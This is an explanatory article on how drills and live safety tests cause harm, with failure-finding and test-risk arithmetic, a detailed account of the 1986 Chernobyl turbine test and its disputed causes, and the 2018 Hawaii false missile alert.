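# Drills and safety tests that caused real accidents or false alarms

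## What are drills and live tests for, and how can they do harm?

Drills and live tests prepare people and equipment for emergencies. Staff practise leaving a building, engineers start a backup generator to see whether it runs, and civil defence agencies send trial warnings through their own networks. These exercises are meant to prevent harm, but they occasionally cause it.

The OECD NEA's *Chernobyl* describes a test of whether a slowing turbine could power a reactor's cooling pumps during a blackout until the diesel generators started. Operators were running this test at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 when a power surge destroyed the reactor. On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency held a missile attack drill. An officer who said they mistook it for a real attack sent a missile warning to phones, televisions and radios across the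 state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (2018), by Wiley, a lawyer at the US communications regulator, reports that the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

### Why idle systems need exercise

Ordinary use reveals most faults in most machines. Someone who drives every day soon finds out if the car won't start. But a hospital's backup generator may stand idle for months, and it looks the same with a dead starter battery as with a working one. This is a hidden fault, a defect that shows only when someone tests the standby system or needs it.

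Maintenance engineers have long treated the search for hidden faults as a job of its own. In 1978 F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap prepared a document for United Airlines that many in the trade regard as their bible, according to Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. The document allows for four kinds of scheduled task: looking for signs of a coming failure, reworking a part before it reaches a set age, discarding a part before it reaches a set age, and looking for failures that have already happened without the operators noticing. The WBDG, an American guide to building design, calls the last of these "failure-finding". It shortens the time a fault goes unnoticed but doesn't prevent the fault.

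The arithmetic behind this is simple. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, set it out for American nuclear plants, whose operators must test their standby equipment on a fixed schedule. If a component develops faults at a constant rate λ, and the operators test it at intervals of length T, then the probability that a test finds it dead is

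p = 1 − e^(−λT),

which is close to λT when λT is below about 0.1. A fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it has been there for half the interval, T/2, before anyone finds it.

In an invented example, a generator develops a disabling fault once in ten years on average, and its owner tests it once a year. Each test has roughly a 10% chance of finding it broken, and a generator that fails the test has been broken for six months on average, so the chance that it is broken on the day of a blackout is about 5%. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%. If nobody tests the generator for ten years, the chance that it is broken at the end of that time is 63%.

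Plans and skills also go out of date, though their decline is harder to calculate. People forget procedures they never use, the colleague who knew where the valve key was kept retires, and the phone number on the emergency card stops working. In *Exercise Descriptions*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lists the uses of a drill: to train people on new equipment, to check that they can carry out a plan as designed, and to maintain their skills. It gives a practice evacuation as an example. FEMA also expects participants to know the plan before the drill, which makes a drill a poor way to introduce a procedure.

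### Drills, live tests and live rehearsals

In a drill, people practice what they should do in an emergency. A live test uses the real equipment or service rather than a simulation. A live rehearsal is a drill in which people also operate the real emergency system.

In an office fire drill, a warden tells everyone to imagine a fire and leads them to the car park. In a live test, a technician sounds the alarm while the building is empty. In a live rehearsal, the warden sounds the alarm during working hours and everyone walks out. The same terms apply to a hospital's backup generator. In a drill, night staff talk through the blackout checklist with the lights on. In a live test, an engineer cuts the mains supply and lets the generator power the wards. In a live rehearsal, the night staff switch the hospital over to the generator themselves, as they would in a real blackout. Any drill is a no-notice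 drill if the organisers don't tell the participants about it beforehand.

FEMA uses the word "drill" more narrowly, for a supervised exercise of one function in one organisation, and it has separate names for larger exercises. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss an imaginary emergency. In a functional exercise, managers make decisions in real time, but they usually simulate the movement of people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations may send crews and vehicles to a real site and act as if the emergency had happened. More realistic exercises can reveal more problems, but they can also do more damage.

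### Four routes to harm

To test a backup, engineers often have to switch off the system it backs up. For example, engineers at a chemical works might test the emergency cooling on a vessel by switching off the normal cooling. If the emergency pump sticks and the batch overheats, the test has caused the same dangerous condition that the pump was there to deal with.

Kim and colleagues describe a nuclear example of this. Operators at some reactors test the valves on the main steam pipes while the plant is running by closing each one partway, typically by a tenth. An operator's mistake or a fault in the test equipment can close the valve completely. This reduces the plant's ability to carry heat away, and the reactor may need a scram, a rapid emergency shutdown usually done by inserting control rods. A plant should come through a scram safely, but that depends on other safety systems working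 when they would not otherwise have been needed.

Drills and tests can do harm even when all the equipment works, because people can confuse them with real emergencies. Suppose a factory tests its gas alarm every Wednesday at noon. A delivery driver who doesn't know this hears the alarm, thinks there is a leak and hits the gate as he rushes to leave. Some months later gas does leak on a Wednesday at noon, and the staff assume the alarm is a test and carry on with lunch. Knowing the fixed timetable would have prevented the driver's mistake, but it led the staff to ignore a real alarm.

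Clear labels help with both. FEMA (2021) advises participants to put the words "this is an exercise" at the beginning and end of every phone call, radio message and written communication. But labels are not always enough. The recording that started the Hawaii drill had the word "exercise" at both ends, and the officer at the alert terminal reported not hearing it. The damage from a false alarm, a warning of an emergency that does not exist, also continues after somebody corrects it. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to the US Senate on behalf of the communications regulator, McGinnis (2018) warned that false alerts can reduce the public's trust in later ones. If that is right, some of the people harmed are those who ignore a true warning years later, and investigators are unlikely to trace that harm back to the false alarm.

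When a test leaves protection switched off or damaged, the problem is harder to spot because nothing happens at first. The test was meant to find hidden faults but has added one, which remains until the next test or fire. For example, a technician might close the water valve on a warehouse's sprinklers to test the alarm without soaking the stock, then get a phone call and leave without reopening it. If a fire starts three weeks later, the sprinklers have no water and the warehouse burns down.

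Kim and colleagues split this kind of harm into protection that is missing only during the test and protection that is still missing afterwards. The first occurs because operators have to take a component out of service to test it. The second occurs when they make a mistake in restoring it, such as forgetting to reopen a valve or calibrating an instrument to the wrong level. Backups offer limited protection against such mistakes, because the same lapse can disable both the component and its backup. A plant may have two valves in case one fails, but an operator might close both for a test and forget to reopen either.

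The remaining part is wear. Kim, Martorell and colleagues, in *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, give the example of pumps and diesel generators that nuclear plants generally test every month, and more often in certain situations. Each test stresses the machine, and repeated testing may wear it out. So the formula given earlier, in which more testing always means fewer undetected faults, holds only if the tests do no damage. Risk analysts often assume they do none, but Kim and colleagues thought this assumption was wrong in many cases, based on the plants' operating experience.

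Finally, a drill can injure the people who take part in it. Suppose a care home practises a night evacuation, and a resident of eighty-six falls on the stairs and breaks her hip. The evacuation itself was dangerous, even though all the equipment worked and everyone knew there was no fire. FEMA tells the organisers of full-scale exercises to watch over safety, particularly where they use props and special effects, and its 2021 advice includes checking that participants carry no weapons without approval. In nuclear plants, testing can gradually raise workers' risk of harm. Kim and colleagues mention the radiation that staff receive while carrying out tests, which is not counted in the usual measure of nuclear risk, the frequency of damage to the reactor core.

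A single accident can involve more than one of these routes. For example, an engineer who switches off an alarm to run a hazardous test both creates a danger and removes the warning of it.

### When an exercise is to blame

Many bad things happen during exercises by coincidence, and these do not count as harm done by the exercise. For example, lightning might strike a substation while its staff are running a blackout drill.

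Tests that failed harmlessly do not count either, because a test-caused failure is damage, disruption or loss of protection that would not have occurred without the test. For example, an engineer tests a hospital generator and it doesn't start, but the mains supply continues and the engineer replaces the battery. People tend to call this a "failed test", although it found a fault and caused no harm.

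Under that definition, we have to ask of every case whether the harm would have occurred without the exercise. We also have to ask whether the exercise created the underlying weakness or only exposed it, because the first answer alone can mislead. If the engineer cuts the mains supply to see whether the generator will take over, and the battery is dead, a ward might go dark for ten minutes. The test caused that blackout, since there would have been none that day without it. But the battery was already dead, so the next real power cut would have darkened the same ward, at a time nobody chose and perhaps with no engineer in the building. If the engineer had instead ruined a sound battery by connecting it the wrong way round, the test would have created the weakness as well as causing the blackout.

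If exercises create weaknesses, there is a case for holding fewer of them or holding them more carefully. But if they expose existing weaknesses, cancelling them means those weaknesses may go unnoticed until a real emergency. This does not excuse reckless tests, since there are usually safer ways to find a fault, such as inspecting a battery instead of cutting the lights in a hospital ward.

Kim and colleagues compare R_D, the risk from faults that arise between tests and that a test detects, with R_C, the risk that the test causes through a disturbance to the plant, wear, mistakes in restoring the equipment or time out of service. They call a test "risk effective" when R_D is greater than R_C, and "risk ineffective" when R_C is greater.

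The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, came to a similar view about its own rules. In *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), it told plant owners that most tests on running reactors were important, but that cutting back on some of them would improve safety. Only a small fraction of the test intervals deserved relaxing. A collection of accidents may therefore give an exaggerated impression of how often tests do harm.

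Few real accidents can be blamed entirely on the test or entirely on an existing fault. At Chernobyl, the operators brought the reactor into a state that no procedure covered so that they could run the test. But in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, also blamed the design of the control rods, a flaw that Soviet engineers had known about since 1983. Its advisers thought that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off an almost identical accident. It is harder to say whether, without the test, the reactor would ever have been so unstable when such a failure occurred.

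Hawaii's false alert also came partly from a weakness that existed before the drill and partly from the drill itself. The agency had no rule to stop one person from sending a missile warning to the whole state, and McGinnis judged that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert. The belief that a missile was coming came from the drill, because its organiser had played a recording that included the words "this is not a drill".

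## How did a safety test lead to the Chernobyl explosion?

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps giving off heat. The pumps that drive water through the core need electricity, and in a blackout the diesel generators take time to start. The designers of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, wanted to fill that gap with the plant's own turbines. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after it loses its steam, and its generator keeps producing a fading current. The engineers at Chernobyl were testing whether that current could run the pumps until the diesel generators took over.

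### Why the plant ran the test

The worst accident that the plant's designers had planned for was a large cooling pipe bursting at the same moment as the plant lost its power supply. One branch of the emergency cooling system would then depend on pumps powered by the slowing turbine. Engineers should have tested this before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983, according to a 1991 report by a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, which the IAEA reprinted with its own report. They didn't, so the reactor ran for more than two years with a safety feature that nobody had shown to work.

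The test had already failed at the neighbouring Unit 3. In a 1982 trial, the slowing turbine could not supply a good enough current for long enough, and the engineers had to improve the equipment that regulates the generator. They tried again in 1984 and in 1985, when the power still fell too quickly, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, an industry summary of the accident. The staff planned another run with new voltage regulators for April 1986, when Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance.

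Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote the test programme and was in the control room during the test. The plant treated it as a test of electrical equipment, unrelated to the nuclear side of the station. According to the World Nuclear Association, the people running the test and those responsible for the reactor's safety exchanged too little information as a result, and nobody warned the operators that the test could endanger the reactor.

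Shteynberg's commission thought the label was wrong. It held that the reactor's designers and the regulator should have approved the test first, because the test changed the electricity supply to pumps that cool the core and required staff to interfere with protective systems. But it also found that the national rules then did not oblige the plant's managers to seek this approval. A second group of Soviet experts, whose report appears in the same IAEA volume, cited the plant's own operating procedures, which required the regulator's clearance for changes that affected nuclear safety. That rule seems to cover this test, though the managers apparently did not read it that way.

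### How the reactor worked

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases heat and more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Let k be the average number of new splits that each split leads to. Engineers describe the state of the chain reaction by its reactivity,

ρ = (k − 1)/k,

which is zero when the power is steady, positive when it is rising and negative when it is falling. Most neutrons come out at the instant an atom splits, but a fraction β, well under 1%, comes out later, typically after some seconds. As long as ρ stays below β, the reaction has to wait for these late neutrons, and the power rises slowly enough to control. Once ρ exceeds β, the reaction no longer needs them, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

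Operators control the reaction with rods of neutron-absorbing material. Pushing the rods in lowers the reactivity and pulling them out raises it. Unit 4 had 211 of them.

The RBMK's cooling water boiled as it passed the fuel. Graphite blocks slowed the neutrons to the speed at which they split uranium best, so the reaction did not need the water, which mainly absorbed neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons, so when water turned to steam, more neutrons survived, the power rose, and more water boiled. Engineers call the pockets of steam "voids" and say that such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

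Another effect, that hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, outweighed this one at high power but not at low power. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) puts the crossover at about 20% of full power, or 640 megawatts (MW) of heat out of 3,200. Below that level, any rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

The designers had underestimated how much steam could increase the reactor's reactivity. They calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise to about 2β and then fall below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed reactivity rising to about 5β without a shutdown.

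The operators also had to deal with xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. It forms in the fuel from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.7 hours. While a reactor runs steadily, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the operators cut the power, there are fewer neutrons to destroy it, but the iodine produced at the higher power keeps decaying into xenon. The xenon builds up for hours and lowers the power, so the operators have to pull out control rods to compensate.

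Withdrawing control rods uses up the operating reactivity margin, the amount of absorption that the rods in the core still provide, counted in equivalent fully inserted rods. Many slightly inserted rods can add up to a margin of eight. The rules at Chernobyl required the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26, and an immediate shutdown at 15. But no instrument at the control desk displayed the margin, and a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. The operators believed the margin was there to help them keep the power even across a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown also depended on it.

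### The night of the test

The times and margins in this table come from the chronology that the IAEA published in 1992.

| Time | Event | Margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators start reducing power for the maintenance shutdown | 31 |
| 03:47 | Power reaches 1,600 MW, half of full power | |
| 07:10 | The computer gives a margin below the limit | 13.2 |
| 14:00 | Operators disconnect the emergency core cooling for the test; the Kiev grid controller asks for a delay | |
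| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction | 26 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power drops from about 500 MW to 30 MW | |
| 01:03 | Power steadies at about 200 MW | |
| 01:22:30 | The computer stores its last full set of data | 8 (calculated afterwards) |
| 01:23:04 | Staff shut off the turbine's steam and the test begins | |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the scram button | |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms register high and fast-rising power | |
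| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates a burst fuel channel | |
| 01:24 | The operating log records severe shocks; the rods have stopped partway | |

On 25 April the grid needed Unit 4's electricity, so the reactor stayed at half power for nine more hours and the test passed from the day shift to the night shift. The emergency cooling stayed disconnected during the delay. The disconnection did not cause the explosion, but the IAEA's advisers took it as a sign of how lightly the plant treated its protective systems.

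The computer had left 12 partly inserted rods out of the low margin figure for 07:10. Dyatlov argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991 that the true figure was therefore at least 15. Shteynberg's commission knew about the error but still held that the staff should have shut the reactor down. By late evening the xenon had passed its peak and the margin had recovered to 26.

At 00:28, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power collapsed. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers attributed this to operator error, but later investigators could not establish the cause. The xenon began to build up again because so few neutrons were left to destroy it. The operators pulled out more control rods, and by 01:03 they had raised the power to about 200 MW and steadied it. The test programme required 700 MW, but Dyatlov decided to run the test at 200 MW.

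The operators then started the two spare cooling pumps, as the programme required, so that all eight were running. The extra flow left very little steam in the core, and the water entering it was only about 3°C below boiling. This was dangerous because water so close to boiling turns to steam with very little extra heat, and at this power level new steam raised the power further.

At 01:23:04 the staff cut off steam to the turbine. Its generator powered four of the eight pumps that sent water through the core, and these slowed as the turbine did. The grid powered the other four. Over the next 35 seconds the flow of water through the core fell by 10–15%. The operator then pressed the scram button, which sent the control rods into the core. Fuel channels began bursting within ten seconds.

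The explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that day, and by the end of July radiation poisoning had killed another 28 people, according to the World Nuclear Association. The authorities moved 135,000 people out of the surrounding area.

### How a scram could raise the power

Each control rod had an absorber at the top and a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called a displacer, below it. When the operators raised the absorber, the displacer kept water out of the space it left. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so replacing the absorber with graphite changed the reactivity more than replacing it with water would have, which gave the operators more control from each rod.

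The core was 7 metres tall. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite displacer sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod started down, the absorber entered at the top and lowered the reactivity there. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons, so the reactivity rose. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out all the water. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

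Normally this didn't matter because enough rods were already partway in. The graphite on those rods had already moved down into the water, and their absorber started to work at once because it was in a part of the core where a lot of fission was happening. But on 26 April nearly all the rods were fully out, and in a scram they all pushed water out of the bottom of the core together. According to Soviet research after the accident, included in the IAEA volume, a scram strongly lowered the reactivity with a margin of 30 rods, lowered it by less than β in the first six seconds with 15, and raised it for the first eight seconds with 7.

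Xenon made things worse because it had collected in the middle of the core, leaving one peak of power towards the top and another towards the bottom. The two halves behaved almost like separate reactors, so the absorbers coming in at the top did little to limit the power at the bottom. There, the rising power boiled water, and the steam increased the power further.

The fuel there overheated and broke up, and the hot fragments turned more water to steam. The enclosure around the core could withstand the pressure from only two burst channels. Shteynberg's commission thought that serious damage to three or four fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods inside the channels, was enough to wreck the reactor. The pressure shifted the heavy plate above the core, jamming the control rods about halfway down. As more channels burst, the core lost its water and the steam had its full effect.

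### The warning from Ignalina

More than two years before the accident, Soviet engineers had discovered that inserting control rods from the top of the reactor could raise its reactivity. They found this fault in the shutdown system in November and December 1983, during startup tests of a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's own Unit 4.

The people who received the results understood much of the danger. In December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's science, wrote that a scram after a reduction to half power might add reactivity. It expected a closer study to uncover other dangerous situations. The start-up teams proposed new rods and a limit on how many operators could fully withdraw. In February 1984 the chief design organisation suggested that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre into the core.

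The design organisation wrote to the plants about this, but nobody put the limit into the operating procedures, explained the effect to the operators or fitted new rods. The IAEA's advisers attributed this to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. The proposed limit might not have helped much anyway. Shteynberg's commission calculated that it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, below the existing minimum of 15.

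An earlier warning came in 1975, when an accident damaged fuel in an RBMK at Leningrad. Dyatlov wrote in a second article for Nuclear Engineering International, in 1995, that the investigators had recommended redesigned rods, a smaller void coefficient and a faster shutdown system. The operators at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

### The operators or the design?

At a meeting of experts in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials blamed the accident on an "extremely improbable combination" of rule-breaking by the staff. The IAEA's advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), found this plausible and based their first report, INSAG-1, on it. INSAG-1 says that the operators deliberately withdrew most of the rods and switched off important safety systems, and that steam then drove up the power and an operator tried too late to stop the reactor.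 The Soviet delegation had not mentioned the fault in the rods. The advisers warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

INSAG-7, a 1992 report, withdrew several of the charges that INSAG-1 had made against the reactor staff. Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 MW, but no such rule existed. The chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling. The staff had also blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had claimed that this signal would have saved the reactor, but the procedures required the staff to block it at low power. If they had left it on, it would have sent the same defective control rods into the core 36 seconds earlier than they actually went in.

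INSAG now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to safety culture, its term for putting safety first at every level from the ministries to the control room. It still faulted the operators, who had let the margin fall below the limit. With the rods so far out, even well-designed ones would have been slow to take effect. The group most strongly criticized the decision to change the test on the spot, when the reactor was clearly not in the state the programme assumed.

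The repairs are also evidence against the original Soviet account. Less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities announced that they would double the minimum margin to 30 rods and keep most of the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Shteynberg's commission pointed out that such measures were inconsistent with an accident caused entirely by the staff.

Dyatlov went further than INSAG, and in 1991 called the design the sole reason for the accident. He had spent nearly four years in prison over it and had received a large dose of radiation, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the design. He admitted that the staff had mistakenly overlooked the fall in the margin, but argued in a 1995 article that this made little difference. By his figures, the loss of seven rods of margin added 0.14 percentage points to the reactivity that the core could gain from steam, which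 was already 2.5–3%.

Dyatlov's calculation covers only part of the problem. A low margin made steam more dangerous, but it also changed what the rods did in a scram. According to the Soviet figures above, a scram would shut the reactor down weakly at a margin of 15 and cause a surge at a margin of 7. Dyatlov's claim that the staff could not have known this is more convincing, since they had no gauge for the margin and no document that explained the danger.

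Dyatlov also defended running the test at 200 MW. He wrote that the 700 MW figure was set for a check of the reactor's safety valves, which was planned first and needed a lot of steam. The turbine test could be done at 200 MW, he argued, and the regulations allowed it. INSAG believed that the staff had settled for 200 MW because they could not get back to 700. Even if Dyatlov was right about the power level, he went ahead with the test when the reactor had just lost nearly all its power for reasons nobody understood.

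### What started the surge

By 1995 even Dyatlov accepted that the margin had fallen to about eight rods, and nobody denied that the rods were faulty or that steam could drive up the power. The dispute was over what happened in the 36 seconds between the start of the test and the scram. In the first Soviet account, the slowing pumps let more steam form, the power began to rise, and the operator pressed the button in response. Shteynberg's commission and Dyatlov held that the reactor was steady until the scram itself set off the surge. INSAG-7 left the question open, though the advisers thought that the falling flow had probably added some reactivity and that the rods had probably been decisive.

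Data from the plant's instruments suggest that the scram triggered the explosion. Shteynberg's commission found no rise in power while the turbine was slowing down, and nothing else that required the staff to act. Its clearest evidence, a signal from the automatic control system, ends ten seconds before the scram, so power could have risen in those last seconds. But the first high-power alarms came three seconds after the operator pressed the scram button. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, and only the effect of the control rods fitted.

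Dyatlov recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff had planned to shut the reactor down with the scram button as the test began. For some reason, he said, the shift foreman gave the order late, and neither the foreman nor the operator showed any particular concern. Dyatlov later named two other witnesses who supported his account. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button.

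The case against this explanation comes mostly from computer models. Three Soviet teams simulated the scram, and their estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. None of the models produced the alarms as early as three seconds after the scram. Dyatlov replied that the plant's system recorded events only to the nearest second, so the real interval could have been almost four seconds, which he thought was long enough to reconcile the models with the recorded alarm times.

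The institute that designed the reactor concluded in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel. It suggested that something else had contributed, such as the pumps failing to move water properly because it was close to boiling. The commission rejected this because tiny changes in the starting conditions gave very different results, and because nobody had found evidence of another cause. The records showed the pumps working until the surge. The designers, like Dyatlov, also had a reason to prefer their own version.

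INSAG and Dyatlov also disagreed about where water was boiling in the core before the scram. INSAG believed it was boiling at or near the bottom, where extra steam would have been most dangerous. Dyatlov calculated that at 200 MW boiling began only near the top.

The scram is the more likely trigger on this evidence, though the slowing pumps may have contributed by warming the water and adding a little steam. The World Nuclear Association still gives both explanations.

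### Did the test cause the accident?

If Dyatlov had called off the test at 01:23, the staff would still have had to shut the reactor down, probably with the same button. Dyatlov thought the reactor would have exploded anyway. Shteynberg's commission came close to agreeing. It thought that from about 00:30 an emergency shutdown for any reason would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If that is right, the experiment with the slowing turbine made little difference to the outcome.

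But the test was also the reason the reactor was in that state. At midnight, by Dyatlov's figures, the margin was still 24 rods. The unit was shutting down for maintenance, so when the power collapsed half an hour later, the staff could have let it keep falling. Their main reason for pulling out more rods and raising the power again was to finish the test. With more rods still in the core, a scram would probably have worked, so the explosion counts as a failure caused by the test.

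A similar explosion might have happened on another night without a test. Shteynberg's commission described how a fault could put an RBMK in the same condition. If the fault made the automatic controls cut the power sharply, xenon could reduce the margin from 26 rods to below 15 in about an hour, with the reactor at 200–300 MW. Trying to shut it down could then have repeated the accident. Dyatlov wrote that operators had occasionally seen power surge alarms after earlier scrams and had dismissed them as false. He came to believe that these surges were real.

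Engineers had already found the fault in 1983, without hurting anyone, but it had not been fixed by the time of the test. Cutting the cooling of a running reactor is not always reckless. American engineers did it at a reactor called EBR-II in the same month as the Chernobyl test, without damaging the reactor. The staff at Chernobyl understandably assumed that they could stop their reactor if something went wrong. They might have saved it if they had abandoned the test at 00:28, when the power collapsed. By 01:23, stopping the reactor meant pressing the scram button, which could trigger the fault.

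## How did a missile drill in Hawaii become a public alert?

The officer who sent Hawaii's missile alert on 13 January 2018 apparently didn't know that he was in a drill.

In April 2017, during tension between the United States and North Korea, Hawaii began preparing for a missile attack. Hara (2018) reviewed these preparations for the governor in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* and found that the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had started siren tests and staff drills before its plan was complete. For example, the agency hadn't settled how to decide on an all-clear message.

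Hawaii's emergency management agency drilled often. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), a retired general's inquiry for the state, counted 26 earlier runs through the missile checklist. In December 2017, managers told every shift to practise the checklist at least twice a week. The agency also switched to new alert software that month, and many staff thought their training on it was inadequate.

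Hawaii's emergency management agency ran many of its missile drills without notice to imitate the conditions of a real attack. Other emergency agencies told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, that they normally set the date and time of a drill in advance.

### The drill at the shift change

The midnight shift had already run one missile drill that night without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run another, unannounced, as the day shift took over at 8:00. According to Wiley, the FCC lawyer who presented the agency's early findings, the supervisor wanted the day officers to practise when it would be hard to respond properly.

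The outgoing supervisor mentioned the planned drill to the incoming day supervisor a few minutes beforehand and put nothing in writing. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the officers about to go home, and so was not in the watch room to oversee it.

At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the watch room, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would warn Hawaii of a real missile. Over the speakerphone, three officers heard a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill".

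The two inquiries differ on why the supervisor's recording included the sentence "this is not a drill." Wiley said that the supervisor had departed from the agency's script for the drill and used wording meant for a real public alert. Oliveira wrote that the supervisor had recorded the notification as given in the checklist manual, which included that sentence for a real attack, and he recommended separate wording for practice. If Oliveira is right, another supervisor who followed the manual could have made the same recording.

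The officers pretended to carry out most of the steps on the checklist. For instance, they called out that they had sounded the sirens but did not touch them. But the checklist marked one step, activating the alert system, as "actual", so an officer had to log in to the real alert software and send a test message. The message was supposed to go no further than a computer gateway run by FEMA.

The software listed the test alert and the real missile alert in the same drop-down menu, and the officer at the terminal chose the real one. When prompted to confirm that he wanted to send "this Alert", he clicked "yes" at 8:07.

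### From the officer's screen to the public

The officer sent his message through AlertSense, a commercial web application. AlertSense passed it to FEMA's gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which more than 1,000 state and local authorities use, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The gateway automatically sent the message to radio and television stations through the Emergency Alert System, and to mobile phone companies through Wireless Emergency Alerts. The phone companies then sent it to their customers' phones.

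McGinnis, who testified to the Senate for the FCC, said that phone companies and broadcasters have no discretion to question an alert they receive. The four national phone companies serving Hawaii relayed the false alert within seconds, and so did most of the broadcasters.

A few broadcasters didn't relay the alert because they hadn't set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. In a real attack, their audiences would have received no warning from them. McGinnis understood that somebody was already fixing this fault, which the false alarm had exposed. Some phones also missed the alert because they were switched off, had no signal or couldn't receive this type of message.

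The sirens stayed silent because they ran on a separate system, and the officers had only pretended to sound them.

Everything after the officer clicked "yes" was automatic, so any check on the message had to come before then. Hara found that some shifts required two people to send a missile alert, but others didn't, and the software couldn't enforce such a rule. A second officer would very probably have stopped this alert, because everyone else who heard the recording in the watch room understood it was a drill.

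The agency also did little to separate tests from real alerts. Staff used the same screen and login for both, and saw the same confirmation question. The question didn't repeat the message, and because the agency had written its alerts in advance, an officer could send one without reading it closely. Wiley said other agencies commonly use a separate login page or program for real alerts. Some software also marks the test screen with a different colour or a watermark.

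The third gap was in correcting a mistake. The agency had no message ready to tell the public that an alert was false.

### Thirty-eight minutes

The times below come from Wiley and Oliveira, whose accounts sometimes differ by a minute or more.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The midnight supervisor starts the drill |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the missile alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, the first sign in the watch room that the alert is public |
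| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false; the midnight supervisor tells the counties over a hotline |
| 8:10 | The director confirms with Pacific Command that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission of the alert |
| 8:19 | Hawaii News Now, a local news outlet, sends a correction to users of its app |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter |
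| 8:23 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the agency's tweet |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They reach FEMA by phone |
| 8:31 | A manager logs in to the software and starts writing the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones and broadcasters |

The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false, but it had trouble telling the public. The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the alert from reaching more phones, such as those of passengers getting off a plane, but it didn't remove the message from phones that already had it or send an all-clear. Oliveira reports that when the day supervisor told the officer to send the cancellation, the officer just sat there, and a colleague took his mouse and sent it.

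In earlier drills, the warning staff stopped after the seventh of the checklist's 20 steps, so they did not practice notifying the agency's leaders or ending an alert. Even the full checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. The planning staff had already noticed that the agency needed an all-clear message. Oliveira thought the delay would not have happened if the agency had prepared one in the previous two months.

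On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it had sent the correction after getting authorization from FEMA. Oliveira found that the agency had never needed to ask. The request accounted for little of the delay, since the staff first called FEMA at 8:26 and had its agreement by about 8:31, after a 45-second conversation. The staff also spent 14 minutes phoning counties and broadcasters before they discussed sending a correction through the alert systems. The manager then took 14 minutes to prepare and send it because there was no template.

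The agency had no other quick way to reach the public. Its missile checklist had no step for telling the press officer. The governor learned at 8:09 that the alert was false, but he later said he couldn't tweet sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password.

### A wrong click or a mistaken belief?

Governor David Ige at first said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", as Fortune (2018) reported the day after the alert. The agency also blamed human error, describing the event as a routine internal test that had gone out to the whole state. This was easy to believe because one wrong choice in the menu was enough to send a real alert.

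The officer gave a different explanation in a written statement soon afterwards. He said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believed a missile was coming. On this account, he chose the real alert deliberately. He later repeated this explanation in an interview, telling the newspaper that he had been "100 percent sure" of the threat and had acted as his training required, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

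The officer refused to speak to FCC investigators, so they had his statement only through the state agency. Wiley said in January that the FCC therefore could not fully judge whether the officer had really believed there was an attack. Wiley also pointed out that the officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill".

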